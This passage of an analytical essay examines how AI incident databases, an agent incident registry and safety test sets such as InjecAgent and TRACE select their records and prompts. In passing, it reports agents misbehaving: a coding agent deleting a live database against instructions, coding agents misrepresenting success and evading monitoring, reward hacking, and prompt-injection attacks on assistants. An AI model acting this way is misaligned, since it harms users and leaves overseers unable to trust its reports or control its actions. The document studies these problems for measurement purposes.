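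Mengesha and colleagues also assume that other companies' chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT did. Even if 40% of the conversations in 2025 were with other chatbots, and their share had stayed at 60%, the overall share would still have fallen to about 44%. "Mitigating" is therefore probably the right class if OpenAI's tests are a fair guide to real conversations. The published weight of 58.6% makes the result look more sensitive to user numbers than it is.

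The method often fails to assign a class. Mengesha and colleagues work through five questions, and only this question and the one on self-driving cars received a class, which was Mitigating for both. The other three, on cyberattacks against large financial firms, investment scams that use deepfakes, and wrongful arrests after facial recognition, were Unclassifiable. For the scams, estimates based on the AIID's records for 2025 ranged from 23 to 970,166 victims. For the arrests, Mengesha and colleagues found a handful of documented cases a year and about 60,000 searches by seven federal agencies over several years. State and local police run most of the searches, but nobody systematically counts them.

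## What systematic reviews document, and how screening is checked

Estimating what a database has missed requires knowing how its editors chose its entries. Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem with published studies. Suppose a drug worked in four of ten equally good trials. A reviewer who discusses those four and only two of the others will make the drug look effective, even if every sentence in the review is true.

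A systematic review makes this harder, because the reviewers set their question, search and selection rules in advance and report them. Medicine also adopted the method because of the volume of research. Page, Moher and colleagues (2021), in *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, point out that without systematic reviews, doctors and policy makers would face an overwhelming amount of it.

The *Cochrane Handbook*, from an international network that produces health reviews, explains how to carry out a systematic review. PRISMA 2020 is a checklist of 27 items that reviewers should report. *PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021) added more detailed rules for reporting searches, which reviewers often described poorly. Good reporting does not guarantee good methods. If one person screened 5,000 studies, PRISMA requires the reviewers only to disclose this.

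### Eight steps and the errors they prevent

1. *Question.* Reviewers of a treatment usually specify the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome. One of Page and colleagues' examples compares reduced doses of certain arthritis drugs with usual care, in patients with low disease activity. A fixed question stops reviewers from drifting towards whichever one gives the most striking answer. Mengesha and colleagues drew on this four-part format for their monitoring questions.
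2. *Protocol.* Before they start, the reviewers write down their plan and deposit it in a public register. Otherwise they could look at the results first and then promote a minor outcome that happened to come out well. They may still change the plan, but readers can see the change and judge the reason for it.
3. *Search.* The reviewers publish every search string exactly as they ran it, with the database, the date and any limits. One example, on treatments for overactive bladder, runs to 50 lines. The team built it from five studies that they already knew, then checked that it also retrieved three others. The main error here is to miss studies that use different words, and a reader can spot a missing synonym only in the full string.
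4. *Inclusion and exclusion criteria.* Precise criteria stop reviewers from judging similar studies differently. Page and colleagues warn against excluding a study for having "no relevant outcome data", because the phrase is ambiguous. The researchers may never have measured the outcome, or they may have measured it and left out a disappointing result.
5. *Duplicate screening.* Two people apply the criteria to each candidate without seeing each other's decisions, then settle their disagreements by discussion or ask a third person. This catches slips and personal leanings. Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, cite a trial in which single screeners missed 13% of the relevant studies.
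6. *Reasons for exclusion.* The reviewers list the studies that came close to qualifying and explain why each one failed. Without such a list, they could quietly drop an unwelcome study.
7. *Flow diagram.* A chart shows how many candidates remained after each stage. In one review, the search produced 1,333 records, of which 1,092 remained after the removal of duplicates. The reviewers read 34 documents in full and included six. The numbers expose any unexplained loss.
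8. *Assessment of bias.* The reviewers judge whether flaws in each study's design, conduct or analysis could have pushed its result away from the truth. They also consider whether some results are missing altogether. This prevents a badly run trial from carrying the same weight as a good one.

### Applying the steps to incidents and prompts

One clinical trial can produce a journal article, a conference abstract and an entry in a trial register. Page and colleagues therefore distinguish a study from the reports about it, much as the AI Incident Database (AIID) separates an incident from the articles about it. The eight steps apply to AI collections roughly as follows.

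| Step | Incident database | Safety test set |
|---|---|---|
| Question | State which harms, systems, countries and years the records should cover | State which behaviour, in which kind of use, the score should measure |
| Protocol | Publish dated rules before editors apply them | Fix the plan before anyone sees how models score |
| Search | List the outlets, keywords, languages and dates | List the sources of the prompts, such as user logs or older test sets |
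| Criteria | Define harm, AI involvement and the limits of one incident | Define what makes a prompt a fair test of the behaviour |
| Duplicate screening | Have two editors judge the same candidates separately | Have two people judge the same prompts separately |
| Reasons for exclusion | Keep a public log of rejected candidates | List discarded prompts, including any that every model passed |
| Flow diagram | Count submissions, duplicates, rejections and incidents | Count candidate prompts, duplicates, rejections and final prompts |
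| Assessment of bias | Judge how well the sources establish what happened | Check the scoring, and whether models saw the prompts in training |

The protocol may matter most for test sets, because designers can run a model on the candidate prompts while they are still choosing which to include. If a model fails 50 of 500 prompts, its failure rate is 10%. If the designers then discard 300 prompts that every model passed, the rate rises to 25%, although the model hasn't changed. The designers may have a good reason to discard easy prompts, but readers need to know that they did.

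The analogy is weaker for incident databases, partly because they are never finished. A medical review has a last search date, and its contents stay fixed until someone updates it. The AIID's records and rules both keep changing, so a flow diagram would soon be out of date. Database editors also can't write a complete protocol in advance. In 2020, for example, few people would have thought to include a rule for AI agents that break out of a test and into another company's servers.

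Medicine's closest equivalent to an AI incident database is the *living review*, which a team updates continually. Page and colleagues note that such reviews may need additional reporting. A database could do something similar by publishing dated copies of its records and rules. After changing the rules, the editors could reassess a sample of old candidates to estimate how much of any later rise in recorded incidents is due to the change.

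The other difficulty is that the "studies" in an incident database are mostly news reports. A trial report describes its methods, so a reviewer can ask how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and how many dropped out. A news article has no methods section, and five articles may all repeat the same police statement. Editors can ask how close each source was to the event and whether the outlets checked the facts independently, but a tool designed to find flaws in clinical trials will not help them much.

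Medical reviewers can also look for missing evidence, because researchers often register a trial before they run it and name the outcomes they will measure. In one of Page and colleagues' examples, the reviewers compared these planned outcomes with the published ones to see whether any were missing. Incident editors have no equivalent list to show which AI failures never reached the press.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

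When two people screen the same candidates separately, their disagreements show how clear the criteria are. The raw rate of agreement can be misleading, however. If most candidates are irrelevant, two screeners who reject nearly everything will usually agree, even if they pick the few that they accept at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

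A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose that two screeners judge 200 candidates:

| | Second screener includes | Second screener excludes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screener includes | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| First screener excludes | 15 | 130 | 145 |
| Total | 55 | 145 | 200 |

They agree on 170 of the 200, or 85%. Each includes 27.5% of the candidates and excludes 72.5%. If their decisions were unrelated, they would both include a candidate 7.6% of the time (0.275 × 0.275) and both exclude one 52.6% of the time (0.725 × 0.725), so chance agreement is about 60.1%. Kappa is therefore (0.850 − 0.601) / (1 − 0.601), or about 0.62. On the scale that Hamilton and colleagues use, a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect" or perfect.

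Screening can be much less reliable at the same 85% agreement if few candidates qualify. Suppose the two screeners both include only five candidates, both exclude 165 and disagree on 30, again split evenly. Chance agreement is now 82%, and kappa falls to 0.17. Of the 35 candidates that at least one screener included, they agree on only five, so the list of included cases depends heavily on who did the screening.

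A high kappa does not show that the screeners are right. If 20 of the 130 candidates that both excluded were actually incidents, kappa would still be 0.62. This could easily happen if both screeners think of harm as sudden and therefore reject slow harms. Duplicate screening catches only the errors that one screener makes and the other does not.

### Language models as screeners

Two studies of AI incidents measured how well a language model agrees with people, but neither measured agreement on whether an event belongs in a database. Mengesha and colleagues tested the model that searched the AIID for their monitoring questions. For each incident, the model decided whether both the subject and the harm matched the question. Three people judged a sample for the question about self-driving vehicles, and four judged a sample for the question about chatbots and self-harm. The table gives the average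 kappas.

| Decision | Vehicles: model and human | Vehicles: two humans | Chatbots: model and human | Chatbots: two humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the subject right? | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Is the harm right? | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Are both right? | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

On the combined decision, the model agreed with people more than they agreed with one another, partly because the people did not agree very well (kappa 0.56). Their low agreement suggests that the question or the records were unclear, in which case nobody can say how often the model was right. One person's answers on the chatbot question matched the model's perfectly, and Mengesha and colleagues suspect that this rater may have seen the model's labels. Without that pair, the model's average would be about 0.75, still above the human figure.

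Mengesha and colleagues call this a sanity check because each average comes from three to six pairs of raters. They used one small, older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and ran it once. Newer models would probably do better. By default, the model received only an incident's title, description and the parties involved, not the underlying articles, so it could not have detected an error in the editors' summary.

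Allmendinger and colleagues used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, and report a kappa of 0.92 against one human coder on 100 incidents. This figure covers the model's labels for incidents already in the pool, such as the type of risk and the company responsible. It does not cover the earlier stage, at which a model decided which records from the OECD's monitor (AIM) were incidents. A model that accurately identifies the company responsible could still classify records as incidents when no harm had occurred.

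Allmendinger and colleagues also had a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, label a tenth of the incidents. Over three runs, its kappa with the larger model was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk but 0.66 to 0.84 for the organisation that had deployed the system, so some labels can depend on the run. Both models come from Anthropic and probably make some of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than either model's agreement with a careful person would be.

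### The problem of rare incidents

Even an accurate screener can admit many events that do not belong if few candidates qualify. *Sensitivity* is the share of qualifying events that the screener admits, and *specificity* is the share of non-qualifying events that it rejects. If 30 of 1,000 events qualify, a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% would admit about 27 events that qualify and 19 that do not.

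| | Admitted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifies | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Does not qualify | 19 | 951 | 970 |
| Total | 46 | 954 | 1,000 |

The model classifies nearly 98% of the events correctly, but about 42% of those it admits do not qualify (19.4 of 46.4 before rounding), because so few of the events are incidents. If only ten of the 1,000 events qualified, that share would rise to 69%.

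Incidents are similarly rare among the articles that AIM's software processes. That rarity may help explain why Allmendinger and colleagues' screening and merging eliminated so many of AIM's incidents. However, the error rates here are invented, and AIM's vote among articles may remove many false incidents.

The usual ways of testing a model can miss this problem. In the example, the model's kappa with the correct answers would be about 0.70, which counts as "substantial". If its developers tested it on 100 qualifying and 100 non-qualifying events, it would admit 90 qualifying events and two non-qualifying ones, so only 2% of its admissions would be wrong. To predict how it will perform on the daily news, they need a test sample with the same share of qualifying events as the news, or they need to adjust for the difference.

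Wrongly admitted events are much easier to correct than missed ones. An editor could read all 46 admitted events and remove the 19 that do not qualify. To find the three missed incidents, someone would have to read the 954 rejected events, and a random sample of 100 would have a 28% chance of containing at least one of the three. Page and colleagues ask reviewers to report whether they let software exclude candidates without human confirmation, and how they tested the software for missed studies. The same information would help users of an incident database judge how much it leaves out.

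### When a model disappears

Most of the models in these examples run only on servers that their developers control or license. If a developer withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer repeat the screening done with it. Mengesha and colleagues' software records the exact model behind every run, which is good practice, but the record doesn't give outsiders access to a withdrawn model.

Outsiders can still check past decisions if the database keeps every candidate, including the rejected ones, along with the model's instructions and answers. A person or another model can then judge the same candidates. This tests whether the decisions were sound, but not whether the original model would repeat them. A database that needs exact repetition could use an open-weight model, because anyone can keep a copy, and keep the other software settings unchanged.

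A replacement model can also create a false trend. Suppose the new model in the earlier example has a specificity of 97% instead of 98%, and nothing else changes. It will wrongly admit 29 events instead of 19, so the number of recorded incidents will rise by 21%. The editors can measure this effect if they run both models on the same candidates before the old one becomes unavailable. After that, they could still make a rougher comparison using a fixed set of candidates with agreed human answers.

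### How well the standards work in medicine

Medical reviewers often fail to report what the standards require. In *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible*, Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues (2024) took a random sample of 100 systematic reviews, which contained 453 database searches, and tried to rerun them. Only 22 searches were reported with all six of the PRISMA-S details they checked, such as the exact date and any limits. Twenty-three of the reviews had no published search strategy. Rethlefsen and colleagues could fully reproduce the searches of only one review.

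Most of these failures came from missing information. The team could compare the old and new numbers of results for only 88 searches. The new number was within 10% of the original for 47 of them, which is 53% of the comparable searches and 10% of all the searches. Six searches differed by more than 1,000%. Comparing the number of results is a lenient test, because two searches can find the same number of studies without finding the same studies.

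Hamilton and colleagues examined what happens when the reporting is good. They chose ten reviews with full search strings and had two specialists rerun the searches independently. The specialists' numbers of results differed from the originals by more than 10% in 58% and 49% of the 43 searches that they could compare. Errors in the strings and undisclosed limits were among the likely reasons. (Hamilton and colleagues made a slip of their own when they summarised the earlier study. They report that 41 of its 88 searches gave similar numbers of results, but 41 is the number that did not.)

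Two other researchers then screened 185 articles again and recalculated the first pooled result in each review. They disagreed with the original reviewers about 13 articles, which gives a kappa of 0.82. Four of the disagreements arose because the published criteria were incomplete or ambiguous. Eight of the ten recalculated results initially differed from the originals by more than 10%, either in the estimate or in the width of its margin of error. After the team investigated the discrepancies and corrected its own errors, five still differed by that much, but none of the ten had changed direction or statistical significance.

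Small inconsistencies therefore seem to matter less than one might fear. However, the researchers screened only articles that the original reviewers had included or listed as excluded, so the test could not detect whether the original search had missed a study, which would be a serious error. The test also covered only ten reviews, so the true rate of meaningful changes could be as high as 28%.

Hamilton and colleagues describe an earlier check by Ford and colleagues with less reassuring results. In eight reviews of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome, the reviewers had missed 22 eligible trials and wrongly included 35. These and other errors reversed the statistical significance of four of the 16 pooled results.

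In 2016, John Ioannidis, a prominent critic of medical research methods, made the broader complaint that researchers were mass-producing systematic reviews, many of them redundant, misleading or serving vested interests. His examples included 21 pooled analyses of statins for an irregular heartbeat in heart-surgery patients, all published within seven years. Some had practically identical results.

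Page and Moher (2016), in *Mass production of systematic reviews and meta-analyses*, largely agreed. They had found 682 new systematic reviews in one month of 2014, and at least a third did not mention a protocol. But they blamed how researchers work more than the method. Universities reward the number of publications, many researchers lack training, and some journals encourage the use of PRISMA without checking that authors follow it. Page and Moher both helped to write PRISMA 2020, so it is unsurprising that they see a need for better enforcement rather than a fault in such checklists.

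In a sample of systematic reviews from one month, the 15% that were Cochrane reviews had more complete reporting than the others. Cochrane's detailed standards for reviewers may explain this, though it may also attract more careful reviewers. AI incident databases are in a weaker position than medical journals, because their editors usually answer to no outside body that could require a protocol or a log of rejected candidates.

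Redundant systematic reviews waste work, and *Definition, harms, and prevention of redundant systematic reviews* warns that they may also lead people to distrust systematic reviews in general. Page and Moher propose replacing a series of competing papers with a living review, which one research community would update on a public website. The large AI incident databases overlap enough that a shared record could save their editors work too. It would have to show which databases each case came from, so that researchers could still use the overlap to estimate how many incidents are missing from all of them.

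## A registry tested against its own selection rules

*The Agent Incident Registry*, a paper published in September 2026, describes a catalogue of 487 events involving AI agents. It reports most of the numbers that a medical reviewer would put in a flow diagram, and it tests how much the registry's main figure depends on which records are counted.

The team has a commercial interest in the subject. All five people who wrote the paper work for Anaconda, a software company that announced on 4 August that it had bought Enkrypt AI, which sells security products for AI agents (Anaconda, 2026). One of the five, Sahil Agarwal, co-founded Enkrypt and runs it. A company that sells such products gains if customers believe that agents are dangerous and that existing tests miss the danger. The team acknowledges in the paper that this conflict is relevant to what they collected and how they labelled it.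 However, their main warning is that the registry's counts do not measure how dangerous agents are, which does little to help sell security products.

### From 602 candidates to 487 records

The team searched 17 kinds of source, including existing incident databases, public lists of software flaws, researchers' reports, the press and court records, and found 602 candidates. They linked candidates that appeared to match, such as those that shared an identifier or a quotation, and a curator reviewed every link. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records.

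The team has quarantined another 52 leads and excluded them from all statistics because it could not retrieve a source to support them. According to Agent Incident Registry's *Submit an incident*, leads from outside contributors are treated the same way if they fail the check.

The paper does not say how many candidates the team rejected as out of scope, although the scope rules exclude whole types of harm. Since 602 minus 115 is exactly 487, either every candidate was within scope or the team rejected the others before it started counting. A record must involve a generative AI system or an autonomous physical machine, and at least one mechanism typical of agents, such as tool use or delegated authority. The team leaves out deepfakes, disputes over training data, audits of bias in a model's output and most cases in which someone merely gets a chatbot to produce forbidden text. It also leaves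 out non-generative software that ranks people or judges their eligibility, so the registry would exclude the biased credit-scoring model in Mengesha and colleagues' funnel.

Each record needs a web page that the team retrieved and a verbatim quotation from it that establishes the event or the flaw. Readers can quickly check whether the source supports the record. But a quotation shows only that someone made a claim, and 30 of the records rest on secondary reports. The rule probably also favours security researchers, who publish detailed accounts of what they find, over companies that prefer not to discuss their failures.

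### Actual and possible harm

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. A month earlier, researchers had shown that an attacker could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. The registry records the deletion as *realised harm*, because a real party suffered a consequence. It records the Copilot case as *demonstrated capability*, because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

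The registry separately records how each case came to light, using four disclosure classes:

| Disclosure class | Records | Realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild: someone observed a real attack or attempt | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure: something went wrong without an attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure: someone reported a flaw in a product | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration: researchers showed what could happen | 86 | 3 | 3% |
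| **Full catalogue** | **487** | **184** | **38%** |

In the registry, attacks and safety failures cause harm while disclosures and demonstrations do not, with only 28 exceptions. But an entry's class does not determine its outcome by definition. One research demonstration counts as realised harm because it ran code on the machines of 16 users who had not agreed to take part.

The overall figure of 38% is therefore close to the share of records from the first two classes (41%). If researchers had published twice as many flaws and demonstrations, with the same results, the overall figure would have fallen to about 24% without any agent becoming safer.

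The high shares in the first two classes are no better as measures of danger, because harmless failures are less likely to become public.

### How the main figure moves

The team bases its main results on a subset of 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. This leaves out cases in which the AI was only the target of an attack, or in which a person acted on its output. It also leaves out machines that do not use generative AI. The share with realised harm depends heavily on choices like these:

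| Records counted | Realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full catalogue | 184 of 487 | 38% |
| The agent acted, any type of system | 124 of 380 | 33% |
| Generative AI, whatever its role | 140 of 441 | 32% |
| Main subset | 81 of 336 | 24% |
| Main subset, high-confidence records only | 70 of 314 | 22% |
| Main subset without its largest source | 81 of 261 | 31% |
| Main subset without its ten largest sources | 67 of 166 | 40% |

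The largest source is Embrace the Red, a security research site. Removing it takes away 75 records, none of which involve realised harm. Much of its output comes from one researcher, Johann Rehberger, who works in bursts. For *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), he published one report a day in August. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists ChatGPT, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot among the products he had covered by the middle of that month. If another such month added 30 records without realised harm to the main subset, the subset's share of realised harm would fall from 24% to 22%.

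The ten largest sources supply 170 of the 336 records, and only 14 of those 170 involve realised harm. Without these sources, the share of records involving realised harm is 40%. That figure is not a corrected estimate, because removing the sources leaves a catalogue with fewer records from security researchers, and there is no reason to think such a catalogue represents agents more accurately.

The usual margin of error also understates the uncertainty. Treating each record as independent gives a range of 20–29% around the main figure of 24%. But records from the same site tend to resemble one another, so the team repeated the calculation by resampling whole sites instead of single records, which widened the range to 15–38%. Neither range accounts for events that nobody disclosed.

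Harm without an attacker makes up a much smaller share of the registry than of another security company's collection, mostly because the two include different kinds of records. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study for the company Cyera, verified 344 incidents relevant to businesses. In 188 of them (55%), an AI system caused harm without any attacker. The equivalent class in the registry holds 92 of 487 records (19%). But Cyera was looking for incidents, while more than half of the registry consists of disclosures and demonstrations. Without those, the registry's share rises to 46% (92 of 202). Cyera's counts are also a little unreliable, since the text lists 19 cases of financial harm and the chart shows ten.

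Totals vary even more. Mawson (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022. Three weeks after the registry's cut-off date, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken problematic steps. Mills relied on unnamed sources, who said most of the episodes had caused no known real-world harm. If 10,000 harmless episodes entered the main subset as separate records, the share of records with realised harm would fall below 1%. But the registry records a whole campaign as one entry, so the same episodes might instead become a handful of records and hardly change the share.

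### Does autonomy cause harm?

In the main subset, 8% of records for assistants involve realised harm, compared with 54% for fully autonomous systems. Autonomy may well make agents more dangerous, but the registry cannot show this because the mix of disclosure classes also changes with autonomy. The next table combines the paper's figures into two groups, one for attacks and safety failures and the other for disclosures and demonstrations.

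| Level of autonomy | Harm in all records | Harm in attacks and failures | Harm in disclosures and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needs approval for important actions | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

Within each group, autonomy makes little difference to the rate of harm. At every level of autonomy, most attacks and failures cause harm, and almost no disclosures or demonstrations do. But attacks and failures make up only 8% of the records for assistants, compared with 56% for fully autonomous systems. This difference accounts for almost all of the rise in the share of records involving harm, from 8% to 54%.

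The team also recalculated each level's share as if it had the same mix of disclosure classes as the full catalogue. From the least to the most autonomous level, the shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise. The 41% figure is especially weak because it depends on classes with only one or two records.

This adjustment does not show that autonomy is harmless either. If autonomous agents cause more harm, a larger share of their records will describe actual failures rather than demonstrations, and adjusting for the mix would then remove part of the effect it was supposed to reveal. There is also no record of the times a person refused an agent's request for approval. To measure the effect of autonomy, researchers would need to know how many tasks agents carry out at each level of autonomy, and would have to compare similar systems doing similar work.

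### What InjecAgent leaves out

The registry is more useful for questions that do not require rates, such as which kinds of failure a safety test set omits. The team tried this with *InjecAgent* (2024), a well-known test set for agents. *InjecAgent* covers one category of attack, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that the agent reads for its user. Zhan, Liang and colleagues went through a published list of 330 tools and found 17 that return content an outsider could alter. They paired one ordinary task for each of these tools with each of 62 attacker instructions, which gave 1,054 test cases. Every case has an attacker because the inclusion criteria required one.

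The registry divides systems into twelve "attack surfaces", such as coding agents, consumer chatbots and memory stores. The team maps InjecAgent to three of them, with 434 cases for office assistants, 434 for browser agents and 186 for coding agents. Each tool appears in 62 cases, so these surfaces include only seven, seven and three tools respectively. Doubling the number of attacker instructions would double the number of cases without covering another surface.

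The count of three surfaces depends on a judgement about which real products the tools resemble. InjecAgent runs all its cases in one generic agent framework, so a literal mapping would give only one. The team also drew up the list of twelve surfaces itself, and one of them is "other".

Every InjecAgent test case has an attacker, so the test set cannot cover the registry's 92 failures without one. These include destructive commands, unrequested posts and malfunctions of physical machines. However, the paper's subtotals imply that 44 of the 92 involved systems without generative AI, which InjecAgent was never meant to test. The main subset gives a fairer comparison. InjecAgent still leaves out something important there, because 38 failures had no attacker, and the 34 of these that caused harm account for 42% of the subset's realised harm.

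Other tests partly cover this. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 scenarios without any attacker. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. According to one page, the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and according to another, the session is in a hot tub at 40 °C. Across the scenarios, one group of general-purpose models, including DeepSeek and Qwen models, carried out the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI did so in at most 3.6% of runs, although several of them left many harmless tasks unfinished.

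The registry's team presents InjecAgent as a worked example, not a survey of agent testing. The team also uses the registry to design its own security tests, so it has some incentive to find gaps in other people's tests.

### What outsiders cannot settle

The paper comes with the frozen records, the decisions on duplicates and the code, so others can recalculate the shares. The labels behind those shares are harder to check. One curator made or settled the first labels, and a second person then reviewed all 487 records with those labels in view. The team reports no kappa because the two judgements were not independent. Relabelling a random sample without seeing the original labels would make it possible to calculate one with modest effort.

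The curator flagged 113 records in which it was debatable whether the agent had acted. With the current labels, 33% of all records in which an agent acted involve realised harm. Depending on how the debatable records are settled, that share could be anywhere from 27% to 42%. This range does not account for labels that seemed clear to the curator but were wrong.

Nobody can tell how many events the registry has missed, either. The team did not sample its sources at random, and those sources overlap. Some were existing incident databases, so a duplicate may only mean that one source had copied another. The team searched in English and did not record where incidents happened, so the registry cannot show which countries it covers poorly. Agent Incident Registry's *About AIR* warns that "counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked". The same page suggests that researchers could use the data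 to measure trends, but the paper rules out using it to measure trends in failure rates.

Public sources also seldom explain why an agent failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, says existing incident reporting is not enough to understand such cases and suggests that details such as the user's prompts would help. In 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources do not show whether a safeguard worked. Successful safeguards rarely make news, so even complete information on the recorded cases would not show how often safeguards work.

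## How prompts and scenarios are chosen for safety tests

A safety test can show how often safeguards work, because testers count a model's successes as well as its failures and know exactly how many prompts they ran. But testers also choose the prompts, and the failure rate depends on that choice. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, which are test sets with a standard scoring method, and recommends that designers map what can and cannot be measured.

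### One failure rate, four meanings

A test set can represent real use, possible attacks, a list of policy categories, or whatever its designers could find. The table shows what a failure rate of 2% would mean in each case.

| Source of the prompts | Meaning of a 2% failure rate |
|---|---|
| A random sample of real use | About one request in 50 goes wrong for the users and period sampled |
| Attacks | About one attempt in 50 succeeds for attackers like these, who can keep trying |
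| A list of policy categories | The average over the list is 2%, and a longer list or different weights could change it |
| Whatever the designers found | The model fails on 2% of this collection, which may resemble nothing else |

Published results from two sources show the difference. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. An agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of the sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of safety test results from Gray Swan, a security startup that also runs contests with prizes for people who can make models misbehave. For one group of 26 models, the tracker lists 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%.

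Zhang's figure comes from people doing ordinary work, though only those whose sessions had entered a public dataset or Transluce's own records. Gray Swan's figure comes from people trying to break the models, so ordinary users should see such failures much less often. A determined attacker could see them more often by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, 15 attempts would give a 35% chance of at least one success.

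The contest rate also depends on who entered. The 4,508 participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each, but only 1,179 of them ever succeeded. Either a skilled minority produced most of the successes, or most participants gave up early. A contest that attracted more experts would probably have produced a higher rate against the same models.

Some collections are useful for choosing what to test but not for estimating how often a problem occurs. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model labelled 43% of them as overeagerness and 6% as reward hacking, which means passing a task's checks without achieving its purpose. A test set in the same proportions would reflect what bothers people who post on these sites and could easily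 neglect cheating that nobody noticed.

### How TRACE got from 200,000 prompts to 1,993

TRACE (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test set from August 2026, documents its selection unusually well. It tests *guardrails*, separate models that flag unsafe prompts and replies, to see whether they also detect unsafe content in a *reasoning trace*, the text that some models write while working towards an answer. Wu, Chen and colleagues compared eight older test sets, dating back to 2023. All eight covered prompts, but none covered reasoning traces, and only one included a wide range of attack strategies.

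The prompts in TRACE come from two public datasets. S-Eval supplied unsafe prompts in nine risk categories, plus versions of each that use ten attack strategies. WildChat supplied real conversations, from which Wu and colleagues took only prompts that WildChat's creators had labelled safe. TRACE's safe prompts therefore represent real use, while its unsafe prompts represent a policy list and possible attacks. It leaves out the real users' requests that WildChat's creators labelled unsafe, though these are the ones a guardrail on a chatbot would have to catch.

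To cover every category in both English and Chinese, Wu and colleagues divided the S-Eval prompts into 18 groups and the WildChat prompts into two. They drew a random 1% of each group, which gave 1,993 prompts. Every eligible prompt was equally likely to be chosen, so the sample should resemble the pool. For example, a category with twice as many prompts in S-Eval has about twice as many in TRACE.

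Other designers might set equal quotas for each category. Suppose a pool holds 9,000 prompts in one category, on which a model fails 10% of the time, and 1,000 in another, on which it fails 50% of the time. A proportional draw would give an overall failure rate of about 14%, and equal quotas would give 30%. Equal quotas are useful for studying the smaller category, but the overall rate then depends on the quotas chosen.

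Duplicates can have a similar effect. If 40 of 100 prompts are rewordings of one request that a model always fails, and the model fails six of the other 60, its failure rate is 46%. If the designers merge the rewordings into one prompt, the model fails seven of 61, or 11%. The same concern applies to InjecAgent's repeated use of a few tools. S-Eval's attacked versions are also near-duplicates, but a 1% draw removes most of them. If an original prompt and its ten attacked versions are all in one group, only about 5% of the originals represented in TRACE would appear more than once.

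Wu and colleagues gave each prompt to four models, which should have produced 7,972 sets of prompt, reasoning trace and answer. They removed sets with a missing trace or answer and kept 5,000. If certain prompts made models stop before finishing, this 37% loss matters more than how carefully the prompts were selected. For example, models might reason about difficult requests for so long that they never answered, and the remaining sets would then contain too few difficult requests.

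Two of the four models had been altered to suppress their tendency to refuse. This gave the guardrails plenty of unsafe text to find, and 45% of the final answers were unsafe. Because that percentage comes from material Wu and colleagues prepared, it doesn't measure how often an ordinary chatbot gives unsafe answers.

The share of unsafe prompts also affects the guardrails' scores. In TRACE it is 57%, probably far higher than in most chatbots' ordinary use. A guardrail that catches 90% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would have an F1-score of 91% on TRACE. This score combines the share of unsafe prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. If only 1% of prompts were unsafe, the same guardrail would score 15%, because most of its alarms would be false. The highest score on TRACE's prompts was 91%, so even the best guardrail there might raise mostly false alarms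 in ordinary use.

Three other language models labelled each item safe or unsafe and quoted the passage that justified the label. The majority decided the label, and people reviewed an item only if none of the models in the majority had quoted the text exactly. This procedure catches invented quotations, but if two models make the same mistake about an item and at least one quotes it accurately, the wrong label stands without human review. A human check of a random sample of the accepted labels would show how often this happens.

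Fourteen of the 18 guardrails did best on prompts, and reasoning traces were generally the hardest to judge. This comparison is more reliable than any single score because the same guardrails judged all three kinds of text, although long reasoning traces may be mislabeled more often.

### Keeping the prompts that beat a model

TRACE drew prompts without regard to whether a model had failed on them. Many designers have good reason to prefer difficult prompts, because a prompt that every model handles safely cannot distinguish between them. This preference becomes a problem when designers use one model to decide which prompts are difficult and then compare that model with others.

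Suppose models A and B each fail on 20% of a pool of 1,000 prompts, and their failures are independent. If the test's designers keep only the 200 prompts that A failed, A's failure rate on the test is 100%. B fails on 20% of those prompts, or 40, so it appears five times as safe as A although the two are equally safe.

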